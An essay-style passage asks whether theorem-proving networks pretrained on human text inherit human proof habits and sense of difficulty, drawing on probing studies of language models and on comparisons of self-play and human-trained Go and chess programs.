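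None of this shows what text pretraining contributes. The paper does not identify which network proposed E, D or the other points, and the full system combined networks trained from random weights with networks pretrained on mathematical text. Without a search, when the networks gave only their single most likely output, they solved 2 of 26 problems that require added points, but with 32 varied samples they solved 9. The points in a finished proof are therefore often not a network's most likely output. One of the searches also made the networks try several types of construction equally often, regardless of the probabilities the networks gave them.

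Recording the proposed points themselves would be more informative. The experimenter would give the same problems to a pretrained network and one trained from random weights, sample a few hundred points from each, and compare them with human practice. Some of that practice is already written down as explicit rules, such as the 18 human heuristics for adding points that Trinh and colleagues tested. One of these extends AO beyond O by its own length when OA and OB are equal and perpendicular. If a network picks up human habits from text, the pretrained network should propose points that fit such rules more often than the other network.

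### GPT-f's shorter proofs

Human readers have also welcomed machine proofs for improving on human ones. Polu and Sutskever used GPT-f to re-prove theorems in the Metamath library, looking for shorter proofs that relied on no additional axioms. They contributed 23, which were accepted into the library. One member of the Metamath community was impressed because a recent effort to shorten proofs across the library had missed them. Another praised a proof for being "more symmetric", since it treated A and B identically, and for not relying on a class of all sets.

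These 23 proofs can't represent GPT-f's usual style, because the team selected them for being short, a quality the community particularly values. Selecting short proofs can also favor symmetric ones, since a single argument that covers both A and B is shorter than two separate arguments. Polu and Sutskever don't say which network found the proofs, so we can't tell from the praise whether pretraining helped. They could have tested this with little extra work, since networks with and without text pretraining attempted the same held-out theorems. Comparing all their proofs of the theorems that both proved would avoid selecting for short proofs.

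### Other reasons a proof may look human

Dividing a proof into intermediate claims is one of the most recognisable features of human mathematical writing, but a reward can encourage it without any human examples. NanoProof's reward is the negative of the proof tree's depth, which is the number of tactics on its longest branch. Suppose a proof takes five tactics to derive a useful fact and six more to reach the goal, all on one branch, so its depth is 11. If the prover first states the fact as a claim, proving the claim and using it become separate branches. Stating the claim takes one tactic and the longer branch takes six, so the depth falls to 7. AlphaProof's reward creates a similar incentive.

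DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained more directly to state such claims, because its early reinforcement learning penalised proofs that left out lemmas from its written plans. The need for this penalty suggests that rewarding correctness alone would not have preserved this human-looking structure. It would be useful to check whether later steps of a proof use each claim, since an unused claim may be there only because training rewarded its presence.

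The search also leaves useless steps in proofs, which makes them look less human. In one representative run, NanoProof's simplifier shortened 59% of the proofs that had more than one tactic. Kripner and Straka give a proof that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for any complex number x. The original has 30 tactics, many of which needlessly rearrange terms and change signs. The simplified proof has three, which move everything to one side, expand it and check that the result is zero. A reader would probably guess that a machine wrote the long proof and might easily think a person wrote the short one, although the same network produced both.

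AlphaProof's published proofs contain similar unnecessary steps. For example, its solution to a Putnam problem about an integral includes a step ruling out the possibility that there are no real numbers.

Useless steps left in the proofs could easily bias a comparison of a matched pair of provers. A stronger prover may take fewer of these steps, so its raw proofs will look tidier and more human even if training on human text has not affected its choice of methods. Matching the provers for strength reduces this bias, and simplifying all the proofs removes much of the rest. The experimenter should also keep the original proofs, because the number of useless steps is a measure of how the prover searches.

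Limits on the search can also affect style. Kripner and Straka allowed NanoProof at most 24 tokens per tactic, which is too few for the long call to `nlinarith` in AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 inequality. They also capped how many of the tactics sampled at each goal could begin with the same token, so NanoProof tries a wider mix of tactics than it would by sampling from its network alone. Both provers in a matched pair would have the same limits, but the limits could still hide a real difference in style by preventing either prover from writing the proofs it otherwise would.

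An experimenter can test for these effects by training both provers under two rewards, such as one that penalises the longest branch and one that penalises the total number of tactics. If the text-pretrained prover states more human-style claims only under the first reward, the reward is at least part of the reason. If it chooses the common human route more often under both rewards, and still does so after cleaning, inheritance becomes a much better explanation.

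## Testing whether human difficulty can be read from the network

Two provers can fail on the same problems for different reasons, and a prover could contain detailed information about what people find hard even if its own failures follow a different pattern. An experimenter can't detect either from solve rates and finished proofs, but can also examine a network's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes a problem.

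The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the activations. If a layer produces d numbers, h₁ to h_d, a probe for human difficulty calculates

predicted difficulty = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The experimenter leaves the network unchanged, chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit the known difficulty of some problems, and tests the probe on others. A high correlation on the new problems shows that the layer contains information about human difficulty in a form the probe can read. A simple probe reduces the risk of a misleading score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, warns that a powerful enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, even if the activations contain no such information.

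### Human difficulty in language models

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) probed 60 language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 500 AMC problems, with difficulty scores based on students' results, and 500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with scores based on other language models' results. They recorded the activations after a model had processed a problem but before it began to answer, and trained a separate probe for each layer and each of the last few token positions.

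The best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with human difficulty on AMC and 0.58 with model-derived difficulty on GSM8K. Even for the models with half a billion parameters, probes reached at least 0.82 on AMC. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that language models encode human difficulty better than difficulty for language models. But the two scores come from different problems, and GSM8K's elementary questions may vary less in difficulty.

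A later study, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), fixed this by training one set of probes to predict human difficulty and another to predict each model's own success rate on the same AMC problems. The probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Some of this gap is probably noise, since the success rates for one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, came from only five attempts per problem.

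When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, it solved more problems, but the correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty that the probe predicted for the model fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. The probe for human difficulty worked as well as before. A model can therefore keep information about what people find hard even as its own pattern of difficulty becomes less like theirs.

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math, through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its success rate on a separate test rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. The probes for human difficulty stayed as good or improved, while those for model-derived difficulty got up to 50% worse in the early and middle layers. After adjustment for training length, checkpoints with better probes for human difficulty tended to be more accurate, while those with better probes for model-derived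 difficulty tended to be less accurate.

This gives some support to the inheritance view, because information about human difficulty survived reinforcement learning. But the run lasted only 67 steps, and the team lacked the resources to repeat it with different random seeds. The decline of the other probes doesn't show that Qwen2.5-Math lost information about its own chance of success, because their target was a fixed set of scores from other models.

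### Wording, topic and length

A probe might respond to something simpler than difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a model, without using a language model, only on how often each word appears in a problem, with extra weight for rare words. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, not far below the probes. The correlation for problem length in words was only 0.15. Much of the information about difficulty evidently lies in which words a problem uses, perhaps because they reveal its topic.

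Translation can partly test whether probes rely on a problem's wording. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, had GPT-5.1 translate about 4,000 AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. Using four language models, they trained probes on each language and tested them on all 21. The correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty averaged 0.80 to 0.85 in the language a probe was trained on and 0.76 to 0.78 in the others, so the probes don't depend on the vocabulary of one language.

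In a model with 32 layers, probes worked best around layer 30 when tested in the language they were trained on, but around layer 16 when tested in another language. Using the later layer between languages lowered the correlation by 0.18, while using the earlier one within a language lowered it by only 0.01. Civelli and colleagues infer that the model first forms a representation of difficulty shared between languages and then makes it specific to the language. But formulas, numbers and topics survive translation, so the probes could still depend on those.

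Adjusting for such features can greatly reduce a probe's correlation with difficulty. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) probed three models on DeepMath problems and got correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with the dataset's difficulty levels. After they controlled for topic, prompt length and the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, the correlations fell to between 0.10 and 0.43. The adjusted figures may be too low, since a problem's topic can be part of what makes it hard. But the unadjusted figures clearly overstate how much the probes detect beyond these three features.

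### Probing a matched pair

All these language models had been pretrained on human text, so the studies can't show whether the information came from that text. Testing that requires probing a matched pair of provers, one trained with human text and one without, which nobody appears to have done.

Both provers would process the same Lean statements, and the experimenter would record their activations before either tried a tactic. The AMC problems in these studies already have human difficulty scores, so they would be a good source once someone had formalised them. A few hundred are enough to train a probe, and the rest could be used to test it. The experimenter should first remove comments and theorem names, because many names in MiniF2F include the contest and problem number, and later AMC problems are usually harder. A prover pretrained on web pages might well have learned that pattern,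 and the probe would then predict difficulty from the theorem's name instead of the mathematics.

The experiment also needs several controls.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Probe an untrained network with the same architecture | Any network would pass on this information from the statement |
| Predict difficulty from length, symbol counts and topic alone | The probe uses only surface features |
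| Test on topics left out of the probe's training | The probe has learned only which topics are hard |
| Shuffle the difficulty scores before training the probe | The probe is fitting noise |
| Adjust for the prover's own solve rate | The probe detects what is hard for the prover, not for people |

An untrained network is a useful baseline for probing that is easy to overlook. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, Amirtha Varshini A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that designs drug molecules and predicted many chemical properties from its activations. An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights gave nearly identical results. The molecule's description already contained the properties, and even random layers preserved them. Random layers could also preserve a Lean statement's length and symbols. Because the two provers share an architecture, the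 same untrained networks can serve as a baseline for both.

The effect of surface features can vary between networks. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) describes probes for the difficulty of formal planning problems, tested on types of task left out of training. Difficulty was based on models' results, not people's. A baseline that used only the type of task had an error of 4.00. For a 27-billion-parameter model, removing everything in the activations that surface features could predict raised the probe's error from 2.72 to 3.60. For a 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the error only from 3.29 to 3.37. The experimenter should therefore apply the controls to each prover separately.

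The adjustment for the prover's own solve rate is the most important, since problems that are hard for people are often hard for provers too. Let P be the probe's prediction, H human difficulty and S the prover's own difficulty, measured as the share of its attempts that fail. The partial correlation between P and H, with S held fixed, is

(r_PH − r_PS × r_HS) / √((1 − r_PS²)(1 − r_HS²)),

where r_PH is the ordinary correlation between P and H, and so on. Suppose r_HS is 0.5 for both provers. In this invented example, the other correlations are:

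| Prover | Probe and human difficulty | Probe and own difficulty | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-pretrained | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Without text pretraining | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.19 |

The unadjusted correlations with human difficulty, 0.7 and 0.5, are fairly close. After the adjustment, most of the second prover's correlation disappears, because its probe was mainly detecting difficulty for the prover itself.

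If solve rates are noisy, which is a bigger problem for the weaker prover, adjusting for them would leave too much of that prover's correlation in place and hide some of the effect of text. Like adjusting for strength, adjusting for solve rates can also remove part of that effect, so the unadjusted figures are worth reporting too.

For the text-pretrained prover, the experimenter can also train a probe on the original English problems and apply it to their Lean versions, as if Lean were another language. If the probe still predicts human difficulty, that would suggest that the prover connects formal statements with information it learned from prose.

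### If the probe succeeds without text pretraining

A probe for human difficulty could work well on a prover that has never processed human prose. Many of the properties that make a problem hard for people, such as the number of cases to check, also matter to a prover. A network that estimates how many tactics remain in a proof, as AlphaProof's does, has to learn something about these properties. Its activations would then help predict human difficulty without containing any information about people themselves.

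There is a precedent in chess. In *Exploring Collaboration between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) connected a language model to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that does not process language, and trained the language model to predict how hard people find chess puzzles. When the language model had access to the engine's activations, its predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.71 with human difficulty. The correlation was 0.45 when it received only the engine's preferred moves and evaluations in words, and 0.22 without the engine. The language model contributed to this result, since it had learned from human text and is much more powerful than a linear probe, but most of the useful information came from the engine.

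A successful probe in the text-pretrained prover therefore proves little unless it clearly outperforms the same probe in the prover trained without human text. An advantage that remained after all the controls would be evidence that the text-pretrained prover had learned from text something about what people in particular find hard. This would be a small example of the information about people that Kumar and Garrabrant worry about, but much less than a model of human psychology.

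### Information the prover doesn't use

Even then, the information might not affect the prover's proofs. Text pretraining rewards a network for predicting many things, including remarks about how hard a problem is, and the network may not use some of what it learns when choosing tactics.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this kind of gap in a language model that was told to answer wrongly when judging statements true or false. They split its activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with a probe for truth, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only on alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random features changed 1%.

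One test is to delete the direction in the activations that the probe uses and see whether behaviour changes. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are h − (h·w)w. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test can miss a quantity the network needs. Suppose a network stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a newly trained probe can recover y from the second. If the network also uses the second copy, its behaviour won't change, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y.

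Jiang found that new probes almost always recovered the original accuracy after such a deletion. The remedy is to train a probe, delete its direction, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. In two small pretrained networks that tracked nested brackets and similar patterns, deleting all these directions removed 71% and 89% of the accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%.

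### Testing whether the prover uses it

The experimenter would repeat this procedure in both provers of a matched pair, then run their normal proof searches with the directions deleted at every step. The target should be the part of human difficulty that length, topic and the prover's own solve rate don't explain. Otherwise the deletion would also remove ordinary information about the problem, such as how long its proof is likely to be, and any prover would perform worse.

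If information about human difficulty helps make the text-pretrained prover fail where people fail, deleting it should weaken the link between the prover's failures and human difficulty. A lower solve rate alone would not show that the prover uses this information. Any damage can change which problems are hard for the prover, so the experimenter should compare the result with random deletions that lower the solve rate by the same amount. The experimenter should also check whether the prover chooses different tactics, since it may still solve the same problems in a less human way.

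An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why random controls matter. They adjusted parts of a Qwen model that they had identified as sensitive to difficulty, to make hard problems register as easier. This lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.135, but adjusting randomly chosen parts lowered it by 0.370. In the other two models, adjusting the identified parts had a larger effect than adjusting random ones.

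A Lean prover's activations can be edited during a search. Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, compared activations on about 7,400 pairs of prompts, one with informal reasoning in words and one without, and added the average difference to the activations while the provers worked. One prover's solve rate on MiniF2F rose from 48.2% to 66.4%, and two others gained 1.5 and 3.7 percentage points. All three had been pretrained on text.

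Unlike deleting a direction, adding one shows only that a prover can respond to it, not that the prover normally relies on it. Lugoloobi and Russell made Qwen2.5-Math more accurate by pushing its activations towards "easy", but this may have worked largely by stopping the model from repeating itself until it ran out of space.

If deletion has no effect on the difficulty profile, the prover could still be using the information in a form that linear probes can't detect. The experimenter should try the deletion at every layer, because Jiang found that deletion does the most damage at a different layer from the one where a probe works best.

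## How the same comparison turned out in Go and chess

Researchers have made a version of this comparison in board games, but not yet for theorem provers. They trained networks of the same kind either on human games or by self-play alone, and measured how strong and how humanlike their play was.

### AlphaGo Zero and a network trained on human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained two Go networks with the same architecture. AlphaGo Zero's network started from random weights and learned from 4.9 million games that the program played against itself in three days, running 1,600 search simulations before each move. The other network learned to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games.

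Each network looks at a position and outputs a probability p(a) for every move a, along with a prediction v of the result. Apart from a penalty on large weights, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

where z is the actual result and π is the set of move probabilities to imitate. For the network trained on human games, π is 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all others. For AlphaGo Zero, π comes from its own search, which usually picks better moves than the network does unaided. As the network improves, so does the search it imitates.

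Silver and colleagues then checked how often each network's favourite move was the one a professional had played.

| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks of layers | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The network that better predicted professionals' moves therefore belonged to the weaker player. (Silver and colleagues write that it also predicted the winners of professional games better, but the errors they list show the opposite.)

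Training on human games raised agreement with professionals' moves by only 5.3 percentage points. A Go position can have hundreds of legal moves, so a network that picks the professional's move half the time without having seen a human game must have learned much of what professionals know. The gap might have been wider if the human games had come from professionals instead of amateurs. These figures are for the networks without search. Search raised the larger AlphaGo Zero from 3,055 to 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, so the full program may have chosen quite different moves from the network alone.

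The two smaller networks were not perfectly matched. Their learning rates followed different schedules, and the first term of the formula was weighted a hundredth as heavily for the human-trained network as for the other. More importantly, the human-trained network got no reinforcement learning after learning to imitate people, whereas a text-pretrained prover usually gets some.

AlphaGo Master is closer to such a prover because it began by imitating human games and then improved with the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. Its rating was 4,858, which is 327 points below the larger AlphaGo Zero's. At that gap, it would be expected to lose about 87% of their games, and it lost 89 out of 100. But Master also used hand-made input features and an older method of evaluating positions, so imitating human games may not be the reason it was weaker. Silver and colleagues don't report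 how often Master's network chose the professional's move. Comparing that figure with AlphaGo Zero's would have directly tested whether human habits survive reinforcement learning.

### What self-play rediscovered

Go players study standard sequences of corner moves, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero discovered several that professionals use, then dropped some of them. After 47 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was also common among professionals, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often.

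AlphaGo Zero's early progress also resembled a human player's. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and influence. But it was very late to understand ladders (chases that can run across the whole board), which people learn in their first lessons.

Ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, are easier for people to learn than for the network trained without human games, though the lack of human data may not be the reason. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so following a long chase takes many layers. The human-trained network had the same design, so testing both on ladders throughout training would have shown whether human games helped.

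### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero applies the same approach to chess and also learned without human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in its network. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation relies on ideas such as king safety and piece mobility, and wrote 116 more themselves. For each concept, they trained probes at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

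Probes could decode many of the concepts, at least in part. In an earlier version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report that a probe in the middle of the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. For many concepts, probes did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, and improved sharply only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. What AlphaZero learned from self-play therefore made these concepts decodable.

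AlphaZero also learned concepts in a roughly human order. It learned the value of the pieces first, and its implied values settled close to those in chess books. King safety and mobility did not matter much until later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, described a similar order after studying games between early versions, before he had seen the other results.

These are mostly concepts that any strong player would need. Programmers put king safety into Stockfish because it helps win games, so finding it in AlphaZero shows that people and self-play discovered some of the same facts about chess. It is weaker evidence about human habits that aren't needed to play well.

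The match was also incomplete. Probes failed for some concepts, especially ones about pawns, although they could use only a small part of each layer and may have missed information spread across many neurons. Stockfish's measure of threats at first became easier to decode during training, then harder as AlphaZero grew stronger. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in another strong chess network, where probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate in the deeper ones.

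### Two histories of the opening

McGrath and colleagues compared AlphaZero's development with five centuries of recorded games. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each move's share. Choosing evenly among White's 20 possible first moves gives an entropy of 4.32 bits.

| First moves | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
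| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, end of training | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| People, top level, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

People at first almost always opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares and slowly added other first moves, while AlphaZero started with all of them and discarded the bad ones. But the human figures combine many players, mostly experts, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner, and its training deliberately added random moves. The two clearly moved in opposite directions, but the remaining gap of about one bit could come from how AlphaZero was trained.

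AlphaZero's choice of chess moves also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a small pawn move and the Berlin defence, which develops a knight. Experts now consider them about equally good, though for many years people thought the Berlin slightly worse. Of four AlphaZero networks trained from different random starts, two gave the Berlin a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high.

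Someone who had trained AlphaZero only once could have mistaken the pawn move for agreement with human tradition, or the Berlin for independence from it, when the choice depended on chance. A prover may also settle on one of two good proof methods by chance, which is another reason to repeat the training runs.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that human games lack. They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with inferior lines that it rejected. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same depth in a good line and a bad one, they looked for a direction v with few nonzero entries such that

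v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Such a direction may represent something that the good plan increases. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

Most of the directions were not useful, so the team filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the relevant positions, training it on some examples and testing it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The team then kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

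Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero would have played.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
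| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be luck, but much less certain than they suggest. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have tested this.

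In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, but the combination was new. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, and that AlphaZero matches ideas to positions differently. If so, self-play can reproduce much of people's knowledge without their habits about when to use it.

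### Maia, a player built to be human

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a chess program built to choose the move a person of a given strength would make, even a mistake, rather than the best move. It adapts AlphaZero's design but learns from games people played on the website Lichess, and it picks moves without a tree search. It matches human moves much more often than earlier chess programs did.

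Maia's design suggests how much it takes to make a chess program play reliably like a human. Its training rewards predicting people's moves, not winning, and it uses no search that could correct human errors. A text-pretrained prover begins with a similar goal, but reinforcement learning then rewards it for finding proofs by any route, and search can reject the steps it first proposes. Training Maia also requires choosing which people to imitate, because beginners and masters play differently. A study of provers requires the same choice, for example between Olympiad contestants and ordinary students.

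Imitating people's choices doesn't require a theory of their thinking, either. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) criticises Maia for not explicitly modelling the cognitive processes behind human decisions, and reports predicting moves 25% better by representing players' behaviour. A prover can likewise learn people's preferences among tactics without a theory of how they think.

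### What carries over to provers

AlphaZero shows that a system can learn human concepts without human data. So even if a text-pretrained prover represents a concept such as symmetry, it may not have learned that concept from text.

The Go results also show that a stronger player can resemble people less, since AlphaGo Zero predicted professionals' moves less well than the player it defeated. Neither resemblance nor strength should be used to measure the other, even though text pretraining increased both in GPT-f.

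### Where games and proofs differ

Silver and colleagues built only four kinds of knowledge into AlphaGo Zero: the rules, the scoring system, the shape of the board and its symmetries. Every game starts from an empty board, and self-play supplies an endless variety of positions against an opponent of equal strength. Even two players moving at random eventually produce a winner, so the program can learn from the first game.

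A prover has no opponent, so its problems have to come from people or their programs. If it starts with random weights, it may also never find a first proof to learn from. It was reasonable to hope that a program could learn Go without human examples, but AlphaGo Zero's success isn't enough on its own to support the same hope for Lean.

A prover with Mathlib also starts with a library of human concepts, whereas AlphaZero had to discover for itself that king safety matters. Chess therefore provides clearer evidence that human concepts can arise independently.

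The human data in the Go and chess experiments were moves without explanations. A Go network trained on human games is most like a prover that imitates human formal proofs, so DeepHOL is a closer parallel than GPT-f. Human proofs still helped DeepHOL slightly. Perhaps self-play overtook human examples in Go because practice was unlimited, while DeepHOL had a fixed set of theorems to practise on. None of the Go or chess programs learned from books about the game, so these results can't show what a network would gain from reading how people think.
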